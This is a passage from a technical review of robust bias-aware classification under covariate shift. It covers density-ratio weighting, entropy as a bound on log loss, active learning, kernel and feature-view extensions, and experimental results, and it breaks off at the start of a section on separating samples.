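| Vehicle | 4 | 8.15 | 1.94 | 36% | 36% |
| Segment | 7 | 4.37 | 2.55 | 68% | 67% |
| Sat | 7 | 13.27 | 2.57 | 10% | 10% |

RBA removed most of the excess loss but barely changed accuracy. On Sat, both classifiers were right less often than random guessing among seven labels, but RBA had the advantage of making its errors with little confidence.

### Estimating the test loss from the predictions

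A developer can compute the entropy of any classifier's predictions from unlabelled test inputs, but for most classifiers this entropy is a poor estimate of the log loss under covariate shift. In the two-cell example with true chances of 0.8 and 0.2, logistic regression's predictions have an entropy of 0.83 bits, while its test loss is 1.46 bits.

For RBA, entropy and expected loss agree under certain conditions. This follows from the equalizer property described earlier, and a direct derivation also shows how far they can drift apart. Let L be the expected test log loss and H the entropy of the predictions on the test distribution. Their difference is

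L − H = Σ p_te(x) [P(y|x) − p(y|x)] log P(y|x),

where P is the classifier's prediction and p is the truth. In the RBA formula, log P(y|x) is α(x) θ·f(x, y) minus log Z(x). The second term drops out, because P and p both sum to 1 at every input. Replacing p_te(x) α(x) by p_tr(x) leaves

L − H = θ · [Σ p_tr(x) P(y|x) f(x, y) − c].

The bracket is the feature averages that the classifier predicts on the training distribution, minus the true averages. Fitting the classifier makes the two equal, so L = H.

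The derivation assumes that the density ratio is exact, that the averages match exactly, and that the support of the test distribution covers that of the training distribution. It also assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both distributions, because the true averages c come from training labels.

The equality holds for the average over all test inputs, but it can fail in every group of them. When the true chance of "+" is 0.8 in both cells, RBA is overconfident in A, where its entropy is 0.65 bits and its loss is 0.73 bits. It is slightly underconfident in B, where its entropy is 1.00 bits and its loss is 0.98 bits. These errors cancel when the cells are weighted by their shares of the test inputs, so average entropy and average loss are both 0.93 bits.

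In practice, the averages are estimated from samples, and the formula for L − H gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose the true training share of "+" is 0.80 but the developer measures 0.82, about one standard error too high for 500 examples. Matching 0.82 gives a θ of 0.393, so the loss exceeds the entropy by 0.393 × 0.02, or 0.008 in natural units (0.011 bits). These small errors can add up when there are many features or large parameters.

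Adding a tolerance turns the approximate equality into an upper bound on the loss. If the developer allows the share to differ from its measured value by up to 0.036, or two standard errors, RBA uses a share of 0.784, because less extreme shares permit more uncertainty. This is below the true share of 0.80, so the entropy now exceeds the loss by 0.008 bits. The theorem by Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart cited earlier covers sampling errors within the tolerance. Segovia-Martín and colleagues prove a version that also covers larger errors. For each feature, they multiply the sampling error in excess of the tolerance by the size of the parameter. The loss can exceed the estimate by at most the sum of these products.

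An illustration in the 2017 kernel paper shows larger gaps between entropy and log loss. With only the input variables as features, RBA had an entropy of 0.93 and a log loss of 0.74. Adding products of the variables up to third order reduced these to 0.73 and 0.53, but did not narrow the gap. The entropy was a cautious estimate of the log loss both times, but it was about 0.2 too high, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the classifier noticeably worse than it was.

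Errors in the density ratio are harder to bound. If the developer uses an estimate in place of α(x), multiplying the estimate by p_te(x) no longer gives p_tr(x). Matching the training averages then does not close the gap, and the developer cannot measure the gap from the labelled training data alone.

### Choosing which examples to label

Liu and colleagues used the entropy bound in their 2015 paper on active learning. In active learning, a program chooses which examples from an unlabelled pool a person should label, usually because labels are expensive. A common strategy, uncertainty sampling, is to choose the example whose prediction has the highest entropy.

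This creates covariate shift by design, because the program chooses examples by their inputs. The labelled examples are therefore not representative of the pool, but the rule relating inputs to labels is the same in both. The RBA formula takes its training distribution from the labelled examples and its test distribution from the whole pool.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the danger with logistic regression on artificial data. The first labeled point was "+", and the second, a nearby point in a corner of the data, was a noisy example of the other class. The classifier drew a boundary between them that extended across the whole input space. Uncertainty sampling then repeatedly requested labels that refined this false boundary. It requested none from the remaining regions, where new labels would have exposed the mistake, because the classifier was confident there. RBA gives those regions a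 small α and therefore high entropy, so they become candidates for the next label.

The bound gives a reason for the strategy, since the entropy of RBA's predictions limits their expected loss, and reducing the entropy lowers that limit. This argument has two gaps. First, labelling the most uncertain example may not be the fastest way to reduce total entropy, and the paper describes such strategies as heuristic. Second, the probabilistic version of the bound relies on limits for sampling error, which usually assume independent examples, whereas in active learning each choice depends on the labels already received.

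The experiment used four UCI datasets, each reduced to two labels:

- Iris has 150 flowers described by 4 measurements.
- Seed has 210 wheat kernels described by 7 measurements.
- Banknote has 1,372 notes described by 4 measurements.
- E. coli has 336 proteins described by 8 measurements.

For each dataset, the researchers randomly split the examples 30 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, and followed each method through its first 20 labels. They paired each of three classifiers (logistic regression, importance weighting and RBA) with each of two ways of choosing examples (uncertainty sampling and random choice), giving six methods. A seventh used RBA and picked the example with the smallest α, ignoring the predicted labels. All the classifiers used the input variables, their squares and their products as features.

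Uncertainty sampling often hurt performance when it used the first two classifiers. On Iris and Seed, both had a significantly higher log loss than logistic regression trained on randomly chosen examples, throughout the 20 labels. On Banknote, this was broadly true for the first 10 labels. They avoided high losses at the start only on E. coli, where the pattern in the labelled examples carried over to the rest.

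The log loss of RBA with uncertainty sampling stayed below 1 bit, the loss of a uniform guess, from the beginning. It was lower than or comparable to that of the randomly sampled methods for every number of labels, and it varied little between splits. RBA with uncertainty sampling also had the highest accuracy for almost every number of labels. Here α affected which examples the classifier learned from, as well as its confidence. With RBA, picking the example with the smallest α was not significantly better than picking at random. The gain therefore seems to have come from combining the density ratio with what the classifier had learned about the labels. With random choice, RBA was not always ahead. On E. coli, both of the other methods had overtaken it by the twentieth label.

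The datasets are small, and the paper presents these results only as charts, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. The researchers also reduced Seed and E. coli to fewer dimensions before estimating densities. To compute α, they divided a smooth density estimate for the labelled examples by a uniform probability for each point in the pool, so α was not a true ratio and its scale depends on the units of measurement. A constant factor in α is harmless in principle, because θ can shrink to compensate, but it interacts with the penalty on θ. On Banknote and E. coli, the scale was extreme enough that the researchers adjusted the penalty.

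Active learning is also an unusually favourable setting for RBA. Every labelled example and its label come from the pool, so the test distribution covers the training distribution and the label rule cannot change. Developers who train a classifier in one place and use it in another cannot rely on either condition.

### Changes in the label rule

The test weight depends only on how often inputs occur. If the label rule changes and the inputs do not, α stays the same. In the hospital example, a new manufacturing process could make the treatment riskier for younger patients without changing the patients' ages. Under the selection rates given earlier, α is 1.67 for younger patients and 0.33 for older ones, so RBA would be more confident about younger patients even though their risk had changed.

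In the table at the start of this section, if the label at x = −1 flips from "−" to "+", the loss is 12.9 bits with α and 3.1 without it. Test inputs below 0 make up 16% of the test distribution. If they were all "+", they would add 1.20 bits to the average loss over all test inputs with α, which is more than the total loss of a uniform guess, and 0.32 bits without it.

On the other side, where test inputs outnumber training inputs, α limits the damage from a changed rule. If the rule reverses at x = 3, the loss is 1.4 bits with α and 8.7 bits without it, because α had already lowered the classifier's confidence there. It would have lowered confidence by the same amount if the rule had stayed constant. RBA makes the damage from a changed rule worse where training inputs outnumber test inputs.

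The entropy can't be used to detect a change like this either. In the two-cell example with a chance of 0.8 in both cells, suppose the chance in A falls to 0.2 after training. RBA's actual loss rises from 0.93 to 1.21 bits, but its entropy stays at 0.93.

How much this matters depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes covariate shift as the main problem in computer vision, where people label different images consistently. It describes changed label rules as common in tables of records, because the tables omit variables that affect the outcome. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives the same contrast and explanation. A shift in an unrecorded variable looks like a change in the label rule. For example, suppose a hospital's records omit kidney disease, which is more common among the patients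 the classifier is used on than among training patients of the same age. The risk at a given age then differs between the two groups, even if the treatment affects every individual in the same way.

Most of the data in the RBA studies described so far are tabular. The 2014 experiments could not expose the weakness to a changed label rule, because Liu and Ziebart drew both samples in a way that kept the rule the same.

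Detecting a change in the label rule generally takes labels from the test population. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each label is in a population, concludes that coping with such a change requires further training, possibly with new labelled examples. Even with labels, the change can be difficult to measure. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when the supports of the two distributions do not match, the existing measure of this change is ill-defined and impossible to estimate from data. It proposes a replacement that developers can estimate from finite samples.

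### The same input in different test populations

The test weight depends on the population as well as the input, so the same input can receive different predictions in different populations. This can happen with the earlier input x = −1, even when the score is fixed at 2x and the training inputs are centred on 0.

| Centre of the test distribution | α(−1) | Probability of "−" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 0.9999 |
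| 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Under the covariate shift assumption, the true probability of "−" at this input is the same in all three rows. For example, a patient could move to another clinic and receive a different estimate of the same risk because the other patients there are older. The difference would usually not match the one in the table, because a new test distribution also changes α at the training inputs, so the classifier must be refit.

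This makes sense for RBA, which aims to limit the average loss over a given population, but less sense if a doctor reads the output as an individual patient's risk. The probabilities are also only as current as the population estimate. If older patients begin to arrive more often, the developer has to estimate the ratio again and refit the classifier, even though the treatment and the training data haven't changed.

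A single input with no known population has no density ratio. Treating that input as the entire test population doesn't help. The adversary in the game could usually give it either label, then restore the averages by adjusting the labels of other training inputs. Those adjustments wouldn't affect the test loss, since the other inputs would never occur at test time, so the safest prediction would be uniform. A service that receives isolated requests from unknown users therefore has to assume a test population to use RBA, and the confidence it reports will depend on that assumption.

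## Attempts to make the predictions less cautious, 2015 to 2017

The RBA classifier can stay close to a uniform guess even when the training data contain good evidence about the labels. This happens when the developer supplies few features or when the input has many variables. Two papers from 2017 describe attempts to make the predictions more informative. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart used kernels to add features. Liu and Ziebart changed the loss and relaxed the assumption about where the feature averages hold.

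### Why the predictions drift towards uniform

RBA makes its most confident predictions where test inputs are rare. With few features, those predictions are enough to match every average, so predictions elsewhere can stay near 0.5, as in the two-cell example. In their 2014 paper, Liu and Ziebart therefore advised developers to choose features that prevent the classifier from being confident only where test inputs are rare.

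Having many input variables causes a different problem, because the ratios for independent variables multiply. Suppose each variable is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in training and 1 at test time. The table gives the median test weight at inputs drawn from each distribution.

| Number of variables | Median α at test inputs | Median α at training inputs | Share of test inputs with α above 1 |
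|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 148 | 6% |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.02% |

Larger parameters could compensate if α were small everywhere, but here it is large at the training inputs, where the classifier has to match the averages. With ten variables, α is about 22,000 times as large at a typical training input as at a typical test input. If the weighted score at the training input is 2, the classifier gives "+" a probability of 0.88 there, but only 0.50002 at a test input with the same unweighted score.

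The extra variables need not be related to the label. A shift in the day of the week on which patients visit a hospital would shrink α just as much as an equally large shift in their ages. The developer's density estimates can also make predictions more cautious. Liu and colleagues warned in 2015 that predictions beyond the labelled examples become overly uncertain if the estimate assigns little probability there, and that an estimate that is too broad undermines the guarantee on the loss.

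### More constraints through kernels

Extra features limit the adversary's choices, but computing a long list of them for every input is expensive. A kernel avoids this cost. It is a function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their feature vectors, the sum of the products of matching entries, without computing the vectors themselves. A common polynomial kernel of order 2 is

K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)².

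For two variables, multiplying out (1 + x·z)² gives the inner product of the vector (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂) with the same vector for z. For an image with 784 pixels, each vector would have 308,505 entries, but computing the kernel takes only the 784 products in x·z. In RBA the features also depend on the label, so the kernel compares pairs: K((x, y), (x′, y′)) = f(x, y)·f(x′, y′).

Kernel methods usually rely on the representer theorem, which applies when a developer minimizes the average loss on a training sample plus a penalty. The best score at a new input is then a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and each training example, so the developer only has to find the weights. RBA instead minimizes the expected loss on the test distribution, for which the developer has no labelled examples.

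Liu and colleagues solved this problem by starting from a version of the theorem in which an expectation replaces the sum. For the test distribution, it gives the score of label y at input x as

s(x, y) = E_te[a(X, Y) K′((x, y), (X, Y))].

Here a(X, Y) is the coefficient of each possible example, and K′ is the kernel for RBA's weighted features, α(x) f(x, y). Since both feature vectors include a test weight, K′ equals α(x) α(X) K. The factor α(X) turns the average over test inputs into one over training inputs:

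s(x, y) = α(x) E_tr[a(X, Y) K((x, y), (X, Y))].

The developer can estimate this expectation from labelled training examples. The test weight α(x) remains a multiplier, so kernel RBA still predicts uniformly wherever α(x) is close to zero.

The developer fits the coefficients by matching average kernel values instead of feature averages. If the kernel is close to 1 for two nearby inputs with the same label and close to 0 otherwise, this roughly means matching the share of each label around every training example. In the two-cell example, it would have the same effect as the extra feature that counted "+" labels only in B.

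Kernels in RBA mainly restrict the adversary, whereas most classifiers use them to draw curved boundaries between labels. Liu and colleagues illustrate this on artificial data with a straight true boundary, which a linear score could already represent. Kernels still lowered both the entropy and the log loss, and they narrowed the gap between the two, so the entropy estimated the loss more accurately.

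However, each extra feature adds another average to estimate. For a fixed list of features, Liu and Ziebart bounded how far sampling error can raise the worst-case test loss above its minimum. Their bound, which assumes the densities are known exactly, is inversely proportional to the number of training examples and grows slightly faster than the number of features.

### What consistency requires

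Liu and colleagues also proved that kernel RBA is consistent, meaning that its expected test log loss approaches the lowest possible value as the training data grow. The theorem requires a universal kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel, whose features can approximate any continuous function, and the penalty must shrink to zero, but not too quickly. If both densities are positive everywhere, the error rate also approaches its lowest possible value.

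Both results assume that the developer knows the exact density ratio, and the paper leaves estimated ratios to future work. The proof also assumes that the loss changes at a bounded rate, which seems to require an upper limit on α(x), but α(x) is unbounded in the example with two normal distributions.

A developer can't tell from consistency how much data is enough. For kernel RBA to predict the true probabilities, α(x) times the fitted function must equal the true score, so the fitted function must equal the true score times β(x). If the true score is 2x in the example with two normal distributions, the function to learn is 2x exp(x − 1/2). It is 3.3 at x = 1 but 73 at x = 3, where training examples are very scarce. The function that kernel RBA has to learn therefore contains the same large ratios that make importance weighting unstable.

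Liu and colleagues showed convergence on artificial data in which the training and test distributions overlapped closely. With 20% of the labels noisy, the boundary moved towards the true one as the sample grew to 400 examples. In a similar problem with 10% noise, they compared kernel RBA with kernel importance weighting on 100 to 300 examples, repeating the experiment 20 times. Kernel RBA improved more steadily, because a few noisy examples with large weights could move the importance-weighted boundary. However, the shift is so small that α stays near 1 over most of the data, and there is little reason for RBA's predictions to be cautious.

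### Results on six datasets

The main experiments used six datasets, with 20 repetitions:

- The UCI datasets Vehicle, Segment and Sat have 18, 19 and 36 input variables. The researchers split each dataset at the mean of one variable, drew 200 test examples from one part, and drew 200 training examples from a narrow region of the other.
- Abalone has 7 measurements of shellfish, which the classifier sorts into three categories. The training sample had 200 infants and the test sample had 200 adults.
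- The other two datasets are pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, 3 against 8 and 7 against 9. The researchers took 2,000 training and 2,000 test images and added random noise to the test images.

The table gives the average test log loss in bits. The first column is the loss of a uniform guess, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of labels.

| Dataset | Uniform guess | Kernel RBA | Kernel logistic regression | Kernel importance weighting | RBA | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
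|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 16.41 | 87.69 | 1.94 | 8.15 | 4.94 |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 9.62 | 83.75 | 2.55 | 4.37 | 4.01 |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 | 205.27 | 111.57 | 2.57 | 13.27 | 8.95 |
| Abalone | 1.585 | 1.58 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 1.59 | 8.73 | 2.09 |
| MNIST 7 v 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| MNIST 3 v 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

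Kernel RBA had the lowest loss on every dataset, although its lead was not always statistically significant. The largest gaps arose because other methods did badly. On Vehicle, kernel importance weighting had a loss of 87.69 bits, while a uniform guess would have had a loss of 2 bits. It was right for a third of the inputs, so its errors must have averaged about 130 bits each. Without kernels its loss was 4.94 bits, so the extra features from the kernel made its extrapolation worse.

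On the same dataset, kernel RBA's loss was 1.92 bits, only 0.08 bits lower than that of a uniform guess. A classifier that always gave the true label a probability of 0.26 would have the same loss, and guessing uniformly among four labels gives it 0.25. On Abalone, kernel RBA's loss of 1.58 bits was practically that of a uniform guess. Kernels reduced RBA's loss by only 0.01 or 0.02 bits on Vehicle, Segment and Abalone, so they did little there to make its predictions less cautious. They reduced the loss more on Sat and the MNIST tasks, by 0.09 to 0.13 bits.

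Tuning accounts for part of the competing methods' losses. Liu and colleagues chose the penalty for plain logistic regression by cross-validation, which fits the classifier to part of the training data and tests it on the rest, so it cannot reveal a shift. For importance weighting and RBA, they weighted each held-out example by β(x), which makes the estimate of test loss unbiased but possibly very noisy. As in the 2014 experiments, RBA avoided extreme losses without needing exactly the right penalty.

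The accuracies show a different pattern:

| Dataset | Random guess | Kernel RBA | Kernel logistic regression | Kernel importance weighting | RBA | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 25% | 38% | 37% | 33% | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Segment | 14% | 71% | 70% | 37% | 67% | 68% | 36% |
| Sat | 14% | 33% | 30% | 28% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Abalone | 33% | 46% | 43% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 39% |
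| MNIST 7 v 9 | 50% | 87% | 85% | 86% | 86% | 71% | 83% |
| MNIST 3 v 8 | 50% | 88% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 75% | 85% |

Kernel RBA's accuracy was never more than three percentage points above that of kernel logistic regression, even on Sat, where their log losses differed by more than 200 bits. Kernels raised accuracy on Sat from 10% to 33% for RBA and by almost as much for logistic regression, so most of RBA's gain came from the features, not the test weight.

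The results on Segment show that a method can avoid a disastrous loss without making informative predictions. Kernel RBA named the right label among seven for 71% of inputs. A classifier with that accuracy could achieve a loss of 1.62 bits by always giving its chosen label a probability of 0.71 and splitting the rest evenly among the other six. Kernel RBA had a loss of 2.53 bits because its probabilities stayed much closer to uniform than its accuracy justified, which a developer without test labels would not have known.

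The MNIST results are the most informative, but they depend on an inexact density ratio. The training images have no noise, so the exact α at a noisy test image would be almost zero, and RBA would predict 0.5 for every image and have a loss of 1 bit. It did better because the researchers estimated the ratio with a regularized classifier, which evidently gave the test images a larger weight.

### Minimizing the error rate instead of log loss

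Liu and Ziebart extended the game to other losses, including 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The predictor may choose labels at random, with probability P(y|x) of choosing label y.

With two labels, the solution has a simple form. Let s be the score of "+" multiplied by α(x), and let the score of "−" be zero. For fixed parameters, the predictor faces a cost of 1 − P(+) + s if the adversary chooses "+" and a cost of P(+) if the adversary chooses "−". The larger of the two costs is lowest when they are equal, which gives

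P(+ | x) = (1 + s) / 2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A straight line with cut-offs replaces the logistic curve. In the two-cell example with a training share of 0.8, the fitted classifier has θ = 0.222 and chooses "+" with probability 1 in A and 0.514 in B. RBA with log loss gave probabilities of 0.83 in A and 0.51 in B. Changing the loss makes the classifier more decisive in A, where few test inputs lie, but barely changes its predictions in B.

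The output also no longer estimates how likely each label is. In A, the classifier chooses "+" with probability 1 although the true chance is 0.8, because always choosing the more likely label minimizes errors. If a user treated that 1 as the chance of "+", the log loss would be infinite whenever the label was "−".

Liu and Ziebart tested the 0-1 version on four UCI datasets. From each dataset they drew 30 shifted samples, each with 100 training and 100 test examples. They compared it with the same game on the training distribution, which ignores the shift, and with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that outputs only a label.

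| Dataset | Number of labels | RBA with 0-1 loss | Same game, ignoring the shift | SVM | Importance-weighted SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | 83.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Vertebral | 3 | 82.3% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Vehicle | 4 | 54.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Spam | 2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The RBA version was significantly more accurate than the others on every dataset except Seed, at a lenient significance level of 0.1. The comparison with the game that ignores the shift isolates the effect of α, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points. The comparison with importance weighting is less trustworthy because the weighted and unweighted SVMs have identical accuracies to three decimal places on all four datasets. Either the weights had no effect or the published table contains an error.

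### Letting the averages carry over part of the way

The generalization distribution p_gen(x) introduced earlier is a compromise between RBA and importance weighting. The developer reweights the training sample to estimate the feature averages under p_gen, and the adversary has to match them there:

Σ p_gen(x) Q(y|x) f(x, y) = E_tr[(p_gen(x) / p_tr(x)) f(x, y)].

The derivation then goes through as before and gives

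P(y|x) = exp((p_gen(x) / p_te(x)) θ·f(x, y)) / Z(x).

The training weight is now p_gen(x)/p_tr(x) and the test weight is p_gen(x)/p_te(x). Moving p_gen towards the test distribution makes the predictions more confident where test inputs are common, but also makes the training weights more uneven. The effect is easy to calculate for the two normal distributions centred on 0 and 1, with the score fixed at 2x.

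| Centre of p_gen | Training weight at x = 3 | Effective sample size | Test weight at x = 3 | Probability of "+" at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (RBA) | 1 | 100% of n | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 3.96 | 78% of n | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 1 (importance weighting) | 12.2 | 37% of n | 1 | 0.998 |

The compromise helps more when there are many variables. With ten variables, and p_gen halfway between the two distributions in each, a thousand weighted examples are equivalent to about 82 unweighted ones, compared with less than one under importance weighting. The median test weight at test inputs is 0.29, compared with 0.0067 for RBA.

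Liu and Ziebart proposed these distributions, written p_gen, in 2014 to include expert knowledge. They illustrated three, and the region of uncertain predictions shrank as the distributions became broader. The 2017 paper also reports log losses for an artificial problem with 5% noisy labels, in which the test distribution surrounds the training distribution. The loss fell as p_gen widened, then rose again when p_gen reached the test distribution, because importance weighting extended the pattern in the noisy sample over the whole space.

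A compromise can do worse than both RBA and importance weighting. In the two-cell example, the true chance of "+" is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. If p_gen puts half its probability on each cell, the feature averages for A and B cancel out in the mixture, and the average share of "+" is 0.5. A uniform guess satisfies that constraint, so the classifier predicts 0.5 in both cells. Its loss is 1 bit, compared with 0.96 bits for RBA and 0.90 bits for importance weighting.

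### Feature views

A developer may believe that only some of the input variables carry over. Liu and Ziebart therefore divide the features into views, each computed from a subset x_v of the input variables. For a view that they assume carries over, the generalization distribution takes x_v from the training distribution and the remaining variables, given x_v, from the test distribution. Everything except x_v then cancels in p_gen(x)/p_te(x), so the test weight of that view is p_tr(x_v)/p_te(x_v). The formula becomes

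P(y|x) ∝ exp( Σ_v (p_tr(x_v) / p_te(x_v)) θ_v·f_v(x_v, y) + (p_tr(x) / p_te(x)) Σ_u θ_u·f_u(x_u, y) ).

The first sum covers the views that carry over, and the second covers the rest, which keep RBA's original test weight.

In the hospital example, suppose that patients' ages shift between training and use but their blood pressures do not, and that the two vary independently. For one older patient, the ratio is 0.1 for age and 1 for blood pressure, so α is 0.1. Age contributes 1 to this patient's score and blood pressure contributes 2. RBA multiplies the whole score by 0.1 and gives side effects a probability of 0.57. If blood pressure forms a view that carries over, only the contribution from age shrinks, so the score is 2.1 and the probability is 0.89.

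The predictions are more confident, but estimating the feature average for blood pressure now requires weighting the training examples by p_te(age)/p_tr(age), which is 10 for the patient in the example. The view avoids a small test weight but brings back the uneven training weights of importance weighting.

Liu and Ziebart tested the log loss version on the same four UCI datasets, treating each variable as its own view. Losses are again in bits.

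| Dataset | Uniform guess | RBA with views | RBA | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.585 | 1.039 | 1.105 | 1.385 | 1.299 |
| Vertebral | 1.585 | 0.577 | 0.830 | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam | 1.00 | 0.853 | 1.804 | 1.981 | 0.969 |

Adding views lowered RBA's average loss on all four datasets, although the difference on Seed was not statistically significant. On Vertebral, ordinary logistic regression predicted fairly well, and RBA without views was slightly worse than the two methods it was compared with, but adding views made it clearly better than both.

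RBA can do worse than a uniform guess. On Spam its loss was 1.804 bits, while a uniform guess between two labels has a loss of 1 bit. If the density ratios and averages had been exact, the expected loss would have equaled the entropy of the predictions, which is at most 1 bit. Spam has 57 variables and the samples had only 100 training examples, so errors in the averages, the density ratio or both must have been large. The label rule did not cause the high loss, because the researchers had selected the samples by their inputs.

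The second experiment used documents written in English and their machine translations into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The classifier sorted each document into one of six categories, using 100 variables from each of two languages. One language was the same in training and test, and the other changed. In the first row of the table, for example, the classifier trained on the English and French versions of 500 documents and predicted from the German and French versions of 500 others, so the French variables form a view that carries over. A uniform guess over the six categories has a loss of 2.58 bits.

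| Training languages | Test languages | RBA with views | RBA | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | German, French | 1.88 | 2.44 | 11.04 | 10.39 |
| English, German | French, German | 1.69 | 2.38 | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Italian, German | French, German | 1.96 | 2.48 | 8.40 | 7.59 |
| English, Italian | German, Italian | 1.94 | 2.54 | 12.72 | 8.31 |

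Without views, RBA beat the uniform guess by at most about 0.2 bits, because the change in one language also lowered its confidence in the other. With views, the margin rose to between 0.6 and 0.9 bits. This is the clearest evidence from the period that a developer can make RBA more informative without losing its protection against extreme errors.

However, the experiment does not include a comparison with an ordinary classifier trained only on the language that stays the same. A developer who knows which language that is could train one. The change of language also goes beyond covariate shift. The same value may point to one category in English text and another in German text, so the relationship between those variables and the label probably changed.

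### Choosing a generalization distribution without test labels

To make this choice, a developer has to know whether the label rule is the same, the ratios are exact, and the training distribution covers p_gen. If so, by the weighting identity, the reweighted averages equal the true averages under p_gen, and any such distribution gives the adversary a valid constraint. In practice, the sample may not be large enough to estimate those averages, the ratio estimates may not be good, and the label rule may differ.

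The effective sample size depends only on the training weights, so a developer with good ratio estimates can use unlabelled data to calculate it for any proposed p_gen and reject those that leave too few effective examples.

Liu and Ziebart used a different check in the UCI experiments. They let a variable carry over if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its training and test distributions, summed over both directions, was less than 0.1. This check needs no labels, but the paper doesn't justify the threshold, and the check ignores the training weights. Suppose a developer adds an unshifted variable to the ten shifted ones in the earlier example. The new variable passes because its divergence is zero. But to estimate its feature average, the developer still has to weight the training sample by the density ratio of the other ten variables, so 22,000 weighted examples again give an estimate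 only as precise as one unweighted example would.

A developer can also choose the p_gen with the lowest worst-case loss, which is an upper bound on the expected test loss if the tolerance on that p_gen's averages covers the sampling error. Segovia-Martín and colleagues used this rule in 2023 to set a similar trade-off between training and test weights, and reported results close to those of the best setting found by trying many values. However, their method makes the tolerance just large enough to leave the adversary at least one permitted rule. This may not cover the sampling error, so the bound is approximate.

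A bound that ignores sampling error can be misleading. In the earlier sample, three of the five examples from B happened to be labeled "+", and importance weighting predicted 0.64 in both cells. The entropy of those predictions is 0.94 bits, but their expected test loss is 1.21 bits.

Researchers can also compare generalization distributions using cross-validation with weighted training labels, but the estimates are noisiest when the shift is large, which is when the choice of distribution matters most.

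None of these checks can detect a change in the label rule. For example, blood pressure could have the same distribution in two hospitals even though many patients in the second take medication to lower it. The same reading would then indicate a higher risk there. Blood pressure would pass the divergence test, and a classifier with views would rely on it fully, whereas RBA would reduce its influence wherever other variables made α small.

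## Estimating the density ratio, from small datasets to deep networks

The guarantees so far assume that the developer knows α(x). In practice, the developer must estimate this ratio from a sample of training inputs and a sample of test inputs. In 2014, Liu and Ziebart estimated the two densities separately and divided one by the other. This can work with a few variables, but density estimates get worse as variables are added, and dividing by a density close to zero magnifies its error. Later researchers mostly estimate the ratio directly, often by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs.

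### A ratio from a second classifier

Suppose the developer pools n_tr training inputs with n_te test inputs and marks each one with its origin. This takes no class labels. A classifier fitted to these marks, called a domain classifier, gives the probability D(x) that input x came from the training set. By Bayes' rule,

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = n_tr p_tr(x) / (n_te p_te(x)),

and therefore

α(x) = (n_te / n_tr) · D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

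The first factor corrects for the sample sizes. With 500 training inputs and 2,000 test inputs, a D of 0.2 gives α = 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the input is equally common in both distributions.

For the two normal distributions centred on 0 and 1, log α(x) is 1/2 − x. This is linear in x, so logistic regression can represent the ratio exactly. If the standard deviations differed, the regression would also need x² as a feature. With real data, the developer rarely knows which features the ratio requires.

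The domain classifier must produce accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses. With equal sample sizes, a D of 0.99 gives an α of 99, and a D of 0.999 gives an α of 999. On a training input, raising D from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the classifier's log loss by only about 0.013 bits, so training does little to determine which value is right, even though α differs by about a factor of ten.

### How an error in the ratio spreads

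If the estimate is k times the true α(x), the score at that input is also k times the correct score. The table shows the effect when the correct weighted score is 2 and the true probability of the favoured label is 0.88.

| Error factor k | Score | Reported probability | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | almost exactly 1 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 1.04 |
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
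| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Overestimating α increases the expected loss more than underestimating it by the same factor. The expected loss approaches 1 bit, the loss of a uniform guess, as k shrinks, but it grows without bound as k grows.

The table keeps θ fixed, but fitting can adjust θ to offset a factor that is the same for all inputs. The harm therefore comes mainly from errors that differ between the inputs where the classifier matches the averages and the inputs where users need predictions.

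Such errors also separate the entropy of the predictions from their expected loss. Write α̂(x) for the estimate and h(x) for the error in the predicted features at x, which is Σ_y [P(y|x) − p(y|x)] f(x, y). The derivation used earlier for a known ratio now gives

L − H = θ · Σ p_te(x) α̂(x) h(x).

Fitting sets the average of h over the training distribution to zero. This closes the gap if the density ratio is exact, but may not if the ratio is wrong.

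In the two-cell example with true chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the correct ratio gives an entropy and a loss of 0.96 bits each. If the developer estimates α in cell B as 1.25 instead of 0.125, the entropy is 0.95 bits, but the loss is 1.07 bits, worse than a uniform guess. A domain classifier too weak to tell A from B would give an α of 1 in both cells. RBA would then be ordinary logistic regression, with an entropy of 0.83 bits and a loss of 1.46 bits.

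### When the two samples separate

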